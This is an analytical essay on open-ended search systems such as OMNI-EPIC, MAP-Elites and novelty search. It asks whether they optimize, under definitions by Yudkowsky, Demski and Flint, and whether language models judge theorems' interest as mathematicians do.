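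The two bridge tasks from the earlier example show how detailed the tasks are. The one written by people has a 50-metre bridge with two-metre gaps between its coloured segments. Claude followed it with a shorter bridge of five segments, each rising and falling by a metre every two seconds, slightly out of step with its neighbour. The robot that later crossed the bridge with both gaps and moving segments started from the skills learned on Claude's bridge.

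In the same run, Claude designed a course of randomly scattered rocks and trees in which touching any obstacle ended the attempt. The robot's failure informed the next version, which had fewer obstacles, arranged in a grid with room to pass between them, and no longer ended the attempt after a collision.

### What the runs produced

To see how varied the tasks would become, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 cycles without training any robots, assuming that a robot would succeed at every task. The tasks soon went beyond the three originals and included dodgeball, sorting parcels from a conveyor belt, waiting on tables in a busy restaurant and clearing debris from a building site while avoiding a bulldozer.

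This is an impressive range for three starting points, but it doesn't show whether a robot could learn the tasks. The simulated robot can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump or do nothing. The prompt states that it can't pick up or stack things and forbids tasks that need this. Yet the restaurant task requires neatly stacked dishes, and on the building site the robot has to pick up bricks, although the code counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it. If the robot had actually been trained, some of these tasks would have gone into the archive as failures and influenced later tasks.

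Many of the 200 were also variations on one another. In one group, the robot always fetches something and brings it back. The surroundings change from a field to connected rooms to two floors with a ramp, which Faldor and colleagues reasonably count as variety. But they also count changes in the number of objects to fetch and a time limit of three minutes instead of five. In the Crafter experiment, asking for more of the same object was defined as boring. Both papers appeal to human notions of interest, and Clune and Zhang worked on both, so the standard evidently leaves much room for interpretation.

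Five shorter runs included training. In the run the paper describes most fully, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected one task as uninteresting. Fifty people watched videos of robots attempting the tasks, and they agreed with the program about whether a robot had succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time.

The remaining disagreement may come partly from the success functions. In one task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from there onto the wall. The model's success function only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drove straight into the wall would pass. Such mistakes affect more than the count of disagreements, because the archive then lists the task for Claude as a skill that a robot has mastered.

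Several further tests changed one part of the system.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system, in the run above | 16 tasks learned |
| Examples drawn from the whole archive, not the most similar tasks | 5 tasks learned |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 tasks learned |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 tasks learned |
| Robots start from an earlier robot's skills | 63.2 per cent of tasks learned |
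| Robots start from nothing, on the same tasks | 36.8 per cent of tasks learned |

The last two rows are medians over five repetitions with 25 tasks each. They support the idea of stepping stones well, since the same tasks became much easier for a robot that had already learned a related one. The middle three rows each seem to come from a single run. Without the failed examples, Claude kept proposing tasks much like those the robot had already failed.

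The zero is the most striking figure, but it may not be due only to removing the request for learnable tasks. The researchers also added a request for rich environments "with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which would make tasks harder in any case. Still, the zero fits with the synonym result. The robot learned nothing from the tasks Claude invented without the learnability request, so the model's sense of what is interesting was no guide to what this robot was ready to learn.

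### What the comparisons can support

Two control versions are most relevant to the argument. One had no archive. The other kept the archive and still asked for learnable tasks, but it did not ask for interesting ones and skipped GPT-4o's check. Faldor and colleagues compared both with the full system on variety and progress.

OMNI-EPIC measured variety by embedding each task's description and code, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, laying a grid over the result and counting the filled cells. The full system filled more cells than either control. The count measures differences in an embedding, however, and Mattson and colleagues showed with robot swarms that things far apart in a general-purpose embedding can still look alike to a person.

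The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each version ran three times, and the paper reports a p-value below 0.05 from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking their members. The six ranks can be divided between two versions in 20 ways, all equally likely if there is no real difference. The full system would then take the top three places in one case out of 20, and one version or the other would do so in two. The exact test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05 in its one-sided form, or below 0.10 in the usual two-sided form.

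Faldor and colleagues don't state what they counted as one observation, so the source of their figure is unclear. They may have treated several measurements from one run as separate, which would overstate the evidence because such measurements are not independent. Or they may have used an approximation meant for larger samples. When all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, that approximation gives z = 4.5/√5.25 = 1.96 and a two-sided p-value of 0.0495, just under the 0.05 threshold. They obtained the same result with coarser grids, but from the same runs. The difference is in the expected direction, but more runs would have to confirm it. A side experiment in *OMNI* that restored Crafter's survival tasks has the same problem, with three runs per method, though the paper's main experiments had ten.

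Progress is harder to measure in a search without a final goal. The usual measure is ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, which comes from a 2020 successor to POET. ANNECS counts tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system eventually solves. Endless small variations could drive up this number, so Faldor and colleagues introduced ANNECS-OMNI, which counts a task only if a language model also classifies it as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored higher than both controls over five runs of each, with a reported p-value below 0.05.

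A system that uses a language model to filter for interesting tasks has an obvious advantage when another language model counts the interesting ones. This matters less here because the full system also beat both controls on plain ANNECS, which has no interestingness condition. Its two scores were identical because the model rated as interesting every task that the robots had learned. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that the system kept producing worthwhile tasks. It could equally mean that the judge accepts nearly every task, as GPT-4o did in the run where it rejected only one, in which case the interestingness condition measures very little.

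Asking for interesting tasks probably makes the results more varied, and it is associated with more solved tasks. But neither paper reports asking anyone whether a task was interesting or worth learning. The fifty viewers judged only whether the robots had succeeded. Claude also wrote every task in the control that left out the request for interesting ones, so its own leanings would shape the tasks with or without that request. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a search optimizes against it.

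### Model-judged interest since 2025

Later systems have applied the idea beyond simulated robots. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), one language model explores a text-based household, a simulated science laboratory or a set of everyday apps. It starts without a task and is prompted to "DISCOVER an interesting task" by trying things out, usually in 10 to 20 actions. Another model then learns to solve the tasks the explorer finds. The explorer declares a task only after accomplishing something, so at least one agent has already completed it, which avoids the trouble OMNI-EPIC had with dishes and bricks.

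*SENSEI* (2025) applies a model's judgments of interestingness at a finer scale. A model that handles both images and text compares pairs of scenes, and the results guide an exploring agent towards the more interesting ones. To find the best result this method could achieve, the researchers wrote their own oracle for a simulated robot at a desk. It counts a scene as interesting if, for example, an object is moving, the drawer is open or the gripper is close to a handle. They note that these rules essentially cover the tasks that come with the simulator, so the standard of comparison, as in Crafter, is a list of what the designers had in mind.

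*Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) deliberately gives up some accuracy for predictors that a language model considers unexpected. The model ranks the columns of a data set by how interesting they are, and the system builds a predictor from the top ones only. Carbon dioxide level predicts almost perfectly whether a room is occupied, but it is an unsurprising choice. The system chose humidity instead, which is less accurate but less obvious. From data on pairs of scientific papers, it produced the rule that papers with a colon in the title are more likely to attract citations.

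The idea has spread furthest in scientific research. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes "AI scientists" that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and draft papers, though often on a topic a person has supplied. Someone or something has to choose which ideas to test, and a survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), reports that language models now rate hypotheses for plausibility, novelty and impact. Some of these judges are only given a prompt, like the one in OMNI. Developers have trained others on peer reviews, which narrows the source of their standard from everyone who writes to people who referee papers.

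Researchers have started to check such judges. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) provides 1,381 research ideas with experts' verdicts for this purpose. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large tests have so far used ideas written by people, while the judges in automated research must assess machine-generated ones.

Descriptions of these systems also differ on whose sense of what is interesting they use. Zhang and colleagues call it human and treat the language model as a way to access it. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), which has a model invent tasks to find out what models can do, cites OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as systems that use a model's "intrinsic notion of interestingness". The prompts don't show which description is right, because a model would answer a request for an interesting task whether it had absorbed human taste or had its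 own.

Leaving out the request for something interesting may reveal more. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on an agent called Eko in a simulated world, with no reward, no curriculum and no prompt to invent tasks, experiment or play. Its activity still came to resemble play and produced knowledge it could reuse. Since no designer had asked for this, any direction Eko took came from the model and its surroundings, although much of the model's behaviour came from human writing.

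For OMNI's purposes, a model's judgement is human to the extent that it matches what people choose. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that exploring agents usually rely on either a hand-picked measure or a language model, and that nobody knows whether either matches what people value.

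## Do formal definitions of optimization cover these searches?

Many of the people who build these searches call them optimization. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) presents the whole family as a branch of stochastic optimization. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, define a quality-diversity (QD) algorithm as one that aims to produce a large collection of solutions that are as diverse and as good as possible. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, treat the problem novelty search addresses as the special case of QD in which every candidate has the same quality. If that quality is 1, the QD score is the number of filled cells.

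These definitions can't settle the dispute, because they describe what the designer is trying to do. A program that filled its grid no better than chance would meet them too. A more useful definition would depend on what a process does rather than on stated aims. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of this kind is generally accepted. Two proposals are precise enough to apply here. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes measuring how unlikely an outcome would be without the process, and Alex Flint proposes checking whether a system keeps moving toward the same outcome after a disturbance.

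### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from two inputs. One is an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better. The other is a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of the process. If p is the baseline probability of an outcome that ranks at least as high as the actual one, then

bits of optimization = log₂(1/p)

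An outcome in the top half of the baseline counts as at least 1 bit of optimization, one in the top quarter counts as at least 2, and each additional bit halves the fraction again.

Lehman and Stanley's maze results give a rough measure of optimization if runs are ranked by whether they reach the exit and random selection of parents is the baseline. Random selection solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, a probability of about 0.1, so a successful run shows log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of optimization. With only 40 runs, the true figure could be from about 2 to 5 bits. Random selection solved the medium maze in 21 of 40 runs, so a successful run there shows just under 1 bit. Novelty search achieved this optimization without ranking robots by their closeness to the exit.

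On the poetry experiment's 25-cell grid, the evolving search scored 130 out of a possible 250, against 76 for 200 unguided poems. Nobody has measured how often an unguided run would score 130 or more, so converting this result to bits requires an assumption. If one unguided run in 1,000 would score that high, the evolving search shows log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of optimization.

The same run can also be ranked by its best single poem. If that poem has a 9, and GPT-4 gives a 9 or better to one unguided poem in 20, the chance that a batch of 200 unguided poems contains at least one that good is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. The evolving search then scores 0.00005 bits. Even if its best poem had a 10, and only one unguided poem in 500 did, it would score 1.6 bits. These are the same poems that were ranked as a collection, so whatever the search achieved lies in the collection as a whole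 and hardly at all in its best poem.

A result of 1.6 bits is not evidence of optimization. If outcomes rarely tie, a run drawn from the baseline averages 1.44 bits, because p is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Demonstrating 10 bits would take far more data than these experiments supply. If five unguided runs all fell short of 130, p could still be as high as 0.45 at 95 per cent confidence, so the runs would establish little more than one bit. Showing that p is no higher than 1 in 1,024, the value for 10 bits, would take about 3,000 unguided runs, or 600,000 poems.

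### What the baseline leaves out

The poetry baseline already contains a great deal of optimization, since GPT-4 can write poems before the search begins. Sixty letters and spaces can form 27⁶⁰, or about 2²⁸⁵, different strings. If 10²⁴ of them, about 2⁸⁰, were passable haiku, producing one would represent about 205 bits of optimization relative to random typing, and the model supplies all of these with its first haiku.

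Neither baseline is the correct one. Bits counted against random typing measure the model's training and the search together, while bits counted against unguided poems measure only what evolution, sorting and selection added. The evolving search would probably show fewer bits against repeated rewriting of one starting poem, which scored 99 (confidence interval 72 to 117). Yudkowsky observes that people make a similar adjustment by habit, giving little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, however unlikely it would be to emerge from random noise.

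The baseline also needs the same number of tries as the search. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula leaves out the number of tries, and the objection matters here because all of these searches make many. If ratings were fine enough to avoid ties, the best of 200 unguided poems would typically score about 8 bits of optimization against a single unguided poem.

Some recent experiments match the budgets. *EliteReplay* (2026) gave MAP-Elites with a language model and plain sampling 72,000 attempts each, starting from the same 1,000 questions. Eight rounds of mutation raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708, but extra sampling would have filled more cells too, so comparing the two finished archives is more informative. Among the 547 questions with at least two solutions in both archives, a pair of solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies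 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for plain sampling. So mutation added variety, although one archive of each kind is too few to estimate p.

Bits also don't measure how a process reached its outcome. Once the prompts named a genre and tone, evolving old poems scored about the same as asking for each combination directly, so the two methods get about the same number of bits against a common baseline. Testing whether evolution helped requires direct requests as the baseline, and evolution added almost nothing over them.

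### An ordering chosen afterwards

If a goal can be chosen after the result is known, any process counts as optimization. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares that the exact sequence they got was the goal. That sequence had one chance in 2³⁰, so the flips would count as 30 bits of optimization. In the same way, a critic could rank a finished archive above every other possible archive and credit the search with an enormous number of bits.

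*Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases but doesn't treat it as a serious threat. The danger is real for novelty search, which has no stated ordering of outcomes. Someone determined to call it optimization can look through the results for a measure that came out well, such as coverage, evenness or evolvability.

The simplest remedy is to fix the ordering before running the search. Pugh, Soros and Stanley described the QD score years before anyone evolved poems with GPT-4, so they can't have designed it to favor that experiment. If a researcher tries K orderings and reports the best, the chance that at least one shows b bits by luck is at most K/2ᵇ. Picking the best of 1,000 orderings therefore cancels about 10 bits of the measured optimization.

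Yudkowsky's own answer is similar. Calling a process an optimizer is justified only if it makes the whole account of what happened shorter. Naming one particular sequence of 30 coin flips as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the account gets no shorter. When a reader pressed the point, Yudkowsky added that for a single problem, stating the goal may not be much shorter than stating the output. The saving is greater when one goal accounts for many outcomes. For example, "a high QD score on whatever grid the user supplies" is a short phrase that applies to robots, poems and prompts.

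Under this answer, there is no need to give a goal to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. The awkward consequence is that someone could argue likewise that MAP-Elites only follows a rule for replacing the occupants of cells. Yudkowsky would prefer to speak of optimization when an observer can't predict the intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final result. MAP-Elites fits that description reasonably well. Nobody can predict which robot will enter the grid next, or from which parent, but a long run will very likely end with fast robots in most of the cells that robots can reach.

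Coverage passes the same test for novelty search in a closed space, because one can predict before the run that large gaps will eventually disappear, whatever robots the search finds. In an unbounded space, one can safely predict only that the archive will keep growing, which is also true of a program that stores random finds.

### Selecting candidates or steering an archive

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimization" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process can produce any of the options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best it has found. What it tried earlier doesn't affect how good a later option is. A controller, such as the steering system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path and never produces the alternatives, so any baseline depends on what someone assumes would have happened otherwise.

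Within one cell, ordinary MAP-Elites is selection, because a robot's speed doesn't depend on which robots came before it, and the fastest one stays. Novelty search doesn't fit, because every addition to the archive lowers the scores of later candidates nearby. Demski mentions searches whose objective depends on their own earlier choices, as it normally does in novelty search, but sets them aside as a theoretical oddity that isn't very interesting for the purpose.

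At the level of the archive, novelty search looks more like control. The program steers a single archive as it grows, and each addition changes what is worth adding next. It never completes two archives and keeps the better one. The missing baseline is less of a problem than it is for a missile, though, because a researcher can restart a simulation as often as resources allow. Restarting takes little compute for a maze but a lot for OMNI-EPIC, where a robot has to train on every task.

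A search can also contain a controller. In Lim and colleagues' system, a language model reads part of the archive and targets an empty cell. Each attempt costs money, so choosing the next one well is a control problem, even though MAP-Elites then selects among the results. OMNI is closer to control throughout, because practice on a dull task can't be undone and changes the agent that attempts the next task. Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction between selection and control, and suggests that it may be better at separating two ways of analysing a process than two kinds of process.

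### Deleting half the archive

A controller should correct its course after a disturbance, and Flint treats this as the defining feature of optimization in general. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess will still find it if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one, they come to rest in a different arrangement and nothing draws them back to the original one.

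Flint's definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require a part that does the optimizing. For a search, the system is the program, its archive and whatever simulator or language model it uses. A natural way to disturb this system is to delete half the archive at random and let the search continue.

**A fixed grid.** The fastest possible robots in the four cells have speeds of 9, 6, 4 and 3, so a perfect QD score is 22. If someone deletes the robots with speeds 9 and 4 from a perfect archive, the score drops to 9. The program keeps altering copies of the other two robots and filing them as before. As long as alterations can lead from any design to any other, the score will return to 22 if the program runs long enough. The target set is the perfect archives, and the basin includes every archive with at least one robot. An empty archive is outside the basin because the program has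 no robot to copy.

Real runs have less time, and the cells that fail to refill would show where the search tends in practice. GPT-4 wrote no limericks in the unguided version of the evolving search. If someone added a limerick to the archive by hand and later deleted it and all its descendants, the search might well never replace it. In that case, the limerick cell would count towards the designer's objective but would not be part of the search's target in practice.

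The grid is also vulnerable to recording errors. Suppose someone changes one robot's recorded speed from 5 to 500 without changing the robot. The basic program never remeasures robots already in the grid, so no correctly measured newcomer can replace this one, and the error is permanent. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (2024) addresses a natural version of this problem, in which the environment shifts and stored measurements go out of date. Retesting the whole archive after every shift keeps nearly all of it accurate, but this becomes impractical when the archive is large or the shifts are frequent.

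In some systems, such as *DEI*, the fitness measure changes during the search. *DEI* evolves programs that fight one another in a simulated computer memory, and this changing fitness decides which program gets each cell of the archive. Even an undisturbed run therefore has no fixed perfect archive to approach. To compare results, *DEI* uses a separate, fixed set of human-written opponents.

**Novelty search.** In the 10-metre corridor, with a minimum distance of 3 metres, an archive of robots that stopped at 1, 5 and 9 metres has no room for another. If the robot at 5 is deleted, any robot that stops between 4 and 6 metres can replace it. The archive then covers the corridor again, though probably with different members. Flint's definition requires only that the cover recovers, because the target can be a set of many configurations.

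If the corridor has no end, there is no finished state to return to. Whether the archive refills a hole depends on where the program gets its parents. If it draws them from the archive, as Bowman and Grindrod's does, some will be near the hole. If it draws them from a current population that is now 500 metres away, the hole may stay. Flint allows goals without a ceiling and counts a person working to get richer as part of an optimizing system, so the target could be 1,000 archive members by a certain time. But a program that stored random finds would also reach that target, and deleting members would only delay it.

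A novelty score is also less stable than a grid. Lee and colleagues prove that it can change by any amount when new finds enter the archive, so a deletion can presumably change it just as much in the other direction. They instead use a smooth estimate of how crowded each region is. They show that novelty search is a special case of their method when the program uses only the ranking of candidates, and their method did better than earlier ones on three of four test problems. The smooth estimate makes the search steadier from one round to the next, but a search of an unbounded space still has no final state.

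OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, which use a model of interestingness, would react differently to disturbances. OMNI regularly rebuilds its set of interesting tasks from the agent's success rates. If someone deleted half the set, the next rebuild would restore it, provided that the language model gave the same answers. Making the agent forget some of its skills would be a more serious disturbance, but OMNI would also partly correct for it, because the agent practices a task more when its success rate on it falls.

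OMNI-EPIC can't rebuild its archive in this way, because the archive records one particular history. Deleting half of it would remove examples from Claude's prompts and, if the trained robots were deleted too, the skills that later robots start from. It would also remove entries that GPT-4o checks new proposals against, so Claude could propose a lost task again and GPT-4o might accept it as new. The run would most likely go differently from then on.

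That alone wouldn't disqualify OMNI-EPIC, since a different path could lead to the same kinds of task. But it is hard to name a target set that is neither too narrow nor trivial. "Archives in which GPT-4o found every task interesting" doesn't work. GPT-4o checks each proposal before it enters the archive, so what the program adds meets that condition both before and after the deletion. If someone slipped a dull task into the archive, no step of the loop would remove it. Likewise, a bottle cap, the standard example of something that isn't an optimizer, keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

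A fair test would be to copy a run at its midpoint, delete half the archive in some of the copies, and let all of them continue. People could then sort the later tasks into kinds without knowing which run each task came from. Even the untouched copies would diverge, because language models sample their answers at random, so a damaged run would count as recovered if its mix of tasks differed from those of the untouched runs no more than theirs differed from each other.

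### Has anyone tried it?

Researchers have run harsher versions on older searches. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, evolved robots to fill a grid in which each robot's square depended on where it stopped, with a limited number of robots per square. Every 300 to 900 generations, they wiped out the robots in all but five randomly chosen squares. The population spread out again each time, and it regained more squares within ten generations after later extinctions than after earlier ones. In some conditions it eventually occupied more squares than a population without extinctions.

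They attribute this to selection for evolvability, because a lineage that spreads quickly over many squares is more likely to have a member on one of the five that survive. Their *Supplemental Figures for "Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events"* (2015), which accompany a second paper, show that extinctions also raised evolvability under novelty search but lowered it under objective-based search. Cully and Demiris cite a similar result for MAP-Elites, in which erasing all but 10 solutions every 100,000 generations led, in some set-ups, to 20 per cent more filled cells and 50 per cent higher average quality.

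This is good evidence that such searches recover from losing nearly everything, but it is less clear that they return to the same target. A search that does better after an extinction can't have been at its best before it. Repeated extinctions also change which lineages survive, so they improve the search as well as test it. A single deletion would better separate the search's ability to recover from the improvement that repeated extinctions cause.

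*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) also uses extinctions, but in a way that preserves variety. Every 20 generations, the program cuts its archive from 72 members to 20 by repeatedly deleting the worse of the two most similar members. It solved 94.2 per cent of mazes, compared with 86.8 per cent for MAP-Elites with the same descriptor, though the archives also differ because only MAP-Elites uses a grid.

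No one seems to have published a deletion test on a search guided by a language model. Passing one would be only a modest achievement, because a program that wrote poems at random and kept the best in each cell would also refill its grid. Even a hot metal bar meets Flint's definition in a way, since its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. *Defining optimization* accepts that such simple systems are optimizers, though boring ones. It would be more informative to measure how much faster a search recovers than random sampling with the same archive, which again uses Yudkowsky's baseline.

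### Changing only the axes, the prompt or the judge

Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different spot, but no such change will send a rolling ball to a different valley. Both count as optimizing systems, so a search can too, even if it can't be redirected. The test also helps to locate a search's target, because the results will change with the designer's axes if the axes are steering the search and stay the same if something else is.

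The choice of axis must also change the results in the intended direction. Suppose one search for stories uses an axis for genre and an otherwise identical search uses an axis for endings. A researcher can test this by scoring both archives on both axes. If each archive does better than the other on the axis its search used, by more than repeated runs differ from each other, the axes had the intended effect.

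Feiden and Garcke show why scoring each search only by its own measure isn't enough. They ran MAP-Elites on 100 mazes with three descriptors and measured the QD score and the share of mazes solved.

| Descriptor | Mazes solved | QD score among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | 86.8% | lowest |
| Average position and movement | 87.8% | between the other two |
| Main direction in each fifth of the run | 86.8% | highest |

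The direction descriptor lets many solutions gather near the exit, where quality is high. This raises the QD score and changes the archive's contents considerably, but it hardly affects the success rate. The QD scores in the last column come from different grids, so they don't show that one archive is better than another.

Prompts can redirect a search strongly, as the poems with a named genre and tone and OMNI's synonym experiment both showed.

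Bradley and colleagues also varied the other parts of their story and opinion searches. Writing the texts with language models of 30 or 70 billion parameters, instead of 13 billion, didn't consistently change the QD score, but people rated the larger models' texts higher. Starting from model-written texts instead of human-written examples led to a similar QD score but changed how well the results matched human preferences. Giving the judging model more worked examples improved human ratings of stories sorted by genre.

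The QD score in these experiments comes from the judging model, so it makes sense that it held steady when only the writing model or the starting texts changed. This also fits Flint's definition, under which a system with a target should reach similar outcomes from different starting points. But the quality that people saw also depended on the writing model, so the designers' axes and judge determined only part of the result, and the score didn't measure what the writing model contributed.

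Nobody has changed OMNI-EPIC's target while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Faldor and colleagues ran a control that didn't ask for interesting tasks, but it also skipped GPT-4o's check, so it changed both the prompt and the judge. A better experiment would keep the loop the same and ask for tasks that people would find dull. If the archive came out much the same, Claude's habits in writing tasks, rather than the instruction, would be directing the search.

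### Verdicts for each search

The answers depend on whether one judges single candidates or the whole archive and, for novelty search, on whether the space has walls.

| Search | What it optimizes, if anything | Baseline for the bits | Bits | Recovery after deletion | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites with fixed quality | QD score of the archive | As many unguided candidates | Yes, wherever it beats the baseline | Yes, in cells it can reach | Follows axes, quality measure and prompt |
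| MAP-Elites with changing quality | The archive, by the current standard | As many unguided candidates, judged by a separate fixed standard | Only by that separate standard | Refills, but towards a moving target | No clean test |
| Novelty search in a closed space | Cover of the archive | Random sampling with as many tests | Yes, for cover; 3.3 for the exit of the hard maze | Yes, with different members | Follows the descriptor |
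| Novelty search in an unbounded space | Spread up to a given time | Random sampling with as many tests | Only for a stated time | No final state to return to | Should follow the descriptor |
| OMNI | Range of tasks the agent learns | Random choice of tasks | Yes, by number of tasks learned | Rebuilds its set of tasks; untested | Follows the prompt |
| OMNI-EPIC | Unclear | The same models without the archive or the request for interest | Needs more runs and an outside ordering | Untested | No clean test |

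OMNI-EPIC's entries are the least certain, mainly because it has no ranking of tasks independent of its own models. Ranking the tasks by GPT-4o's verdicts shows very little optimization. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, GPT-4o accepted 22 of 23 proposals, so its check added log₂(23/22), or 0.06 bits, to each accepted task. Any sizeable optimization for interestingness must come from Claude's proposals and the archive that informs them. Measuring it would require an independent ranking, most obviously from people.

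## Do models find interesting what people find interesting?

Gangloff ranks theorems by how interesting people find them, based on choices mathematicians have already made. Mathematicians name a few theorems, put some on lists of landmarks and pass over most of the rest. If a language model has learned what people find interesting, as Zhang and colleagues assume in OMNI, it should rate the theorems that people single out highly.

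### Theorems that mathematicians single out

The main data come from Mathlib, a library of about 237,000 hand-written theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The data include three groups of theorems that hardly overlap. The 3,205 marked theorems are included among the main results in the notes at the top of their files. The listed theorems appear on one of four lists, which range from 100 famous theorems to the topics of an undergraduate degree. The 1,684 named theorems are called by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem", in a comment.

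Gangloff compares two ways of predicting these choices. The first uses measurements available as soon as someone has proved the theorem. These include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and the number of areas of mathematics the proof draws on. A statistical model gives each measurement a weight, and Gangloff tests the weights on files not used to fit them. The second uses a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is given the statement without the theorem's name and rates from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider it.

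The measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the predictor ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not, when both come from the same area of mathematics. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Theorems ranked by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
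| How much later theorems use them | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All measurements available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measurements and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Mathlib has about 73 unmarked theorems for every marked one. In a batch of 74 theorems with one marked, the measurements would rank the marked theorem about 17th on average, the language model about 19th, and the two together about 15th. A random order would put it in the middle on average. The model's ranking therefore partly agrees with people's judgments, but a search that kept only the model's top few finds would often lose the one people would have marked.

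The comparison favored the measurements, because Gangloff fitted their weights to human selections but gave the model only each theorem's statement and no examples. When Gangloff added the proof, for about 24,000 theorems, the model roughly tied with the measurements on marked and named theorems and scored higher on listed ones, 0.820 to 0.775.

Gangloff attributes that lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. The model's lead was about the same on every list, including the undergraduate one, and it had no lead on named theorems. If it had merely remembered famous statements, it should have had its largest lead on the lists of famous theorems and also led on named theorems.

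The prompt may have contributed to this result. It defines "interesting" as how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the theorem, and the top of its scale is "a famous landmark theorem". A model that follows this wording rates a theorem's reputation. A program searching for new theorems needs a different judgement, because the theorems it finds have no reputation yet.

### How much of the standard mathematicians share

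Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three groups of theorems, with a small adjustment for each group. Without the adjustments, the AUROC for marked theorems falls from 0.783 to 0.758. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights alone keep (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91 per cent, of the improvement over guessing. They keep 99 per cent for listed theorems and 98 per cent for named theorems.

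Each group helped determine the shared weights, so this test is lenient. A stricter test fits the weights to one group and uses them to rank another. Weights fitted to named theorems rank marked ones with an AUROC of 0.706, which by the same calculation keeps 73 per cent of the signal. Across the six possible pairings, the weights keep between 73 and 95 per cent. Even by this stricter test, people who write documentation, compile lists and name theorems agree a lot.

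The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, which build on a deep chain of earlier results from several areas, and which bear little resemblance to earlier theorems. Separate weights for each area of mathematics do not seem necessary, since the predictions got slightly worse when Gangloff fitted them for areas such as algebra and probability.

Individual authors differ in taste. Gangloff took about 500 prolific authors and looked at which of their results they chose to state in their papers' introductions. Gangloff split each author's papers in half and estimated from each half how far the author's weights departed from everyone's. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. So personal taste is stable, but allowing for it raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

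These comparisons leave out much of what people mean by taste. An author decides which results to put in the introduction only after choosing a subject and writing the paper. Gangloff also compares algebra theorems only with other algebra theorems, so a preference for algebra over probability can't show up. Mathematicians seem to agree on which results stand out within a body of work, but they may disagree about which bodies of work deserve attention. A search without a fixed objective also requires that choice.

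### Selection as a stand-in for interest

The study assumes that the more interesting people find a theorem, the more likely they are to single it out. Gangloff lists exceptions: famous authors get more citations, theorems are named after whoever came first, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups, so a pattern found in all three groups is unlikely to come from any one distortion.

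That is reasonable, but there is another explanation for part of the pattern in marked theorems. The other theorems in a file often build up to its main result, so that result will have a deep chain of results beneath it whether or not anyone finds it interesting.

The people who made the selections also share a mathematical culture. Gangloff therefore applied weights fitted to Mathlib to Metamath, a library with a different community and logic. These weights ranked Metamath's listed theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). However, both libraries take those theorems from the same list of 100, so the two communities did not choose them independently. For theorems whose names don't honour a person, such as the commutative law, the Mathlib weights did worse than guessing (0.416).

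Ordinary research papers provide a test with many more independent choices. In about 20,000 papers from 2010 to 2018, the language model ranked results that the authors stated in the introduction above other results from the same paper 67 per cent of the time. It did slightly better on papers that appeared after its release, so its accuracy was not simply due to memorization. It was less accurate at predicting citations, ranking results that other authors later cited above uncited ones from the same paper 59 per cent of the time.

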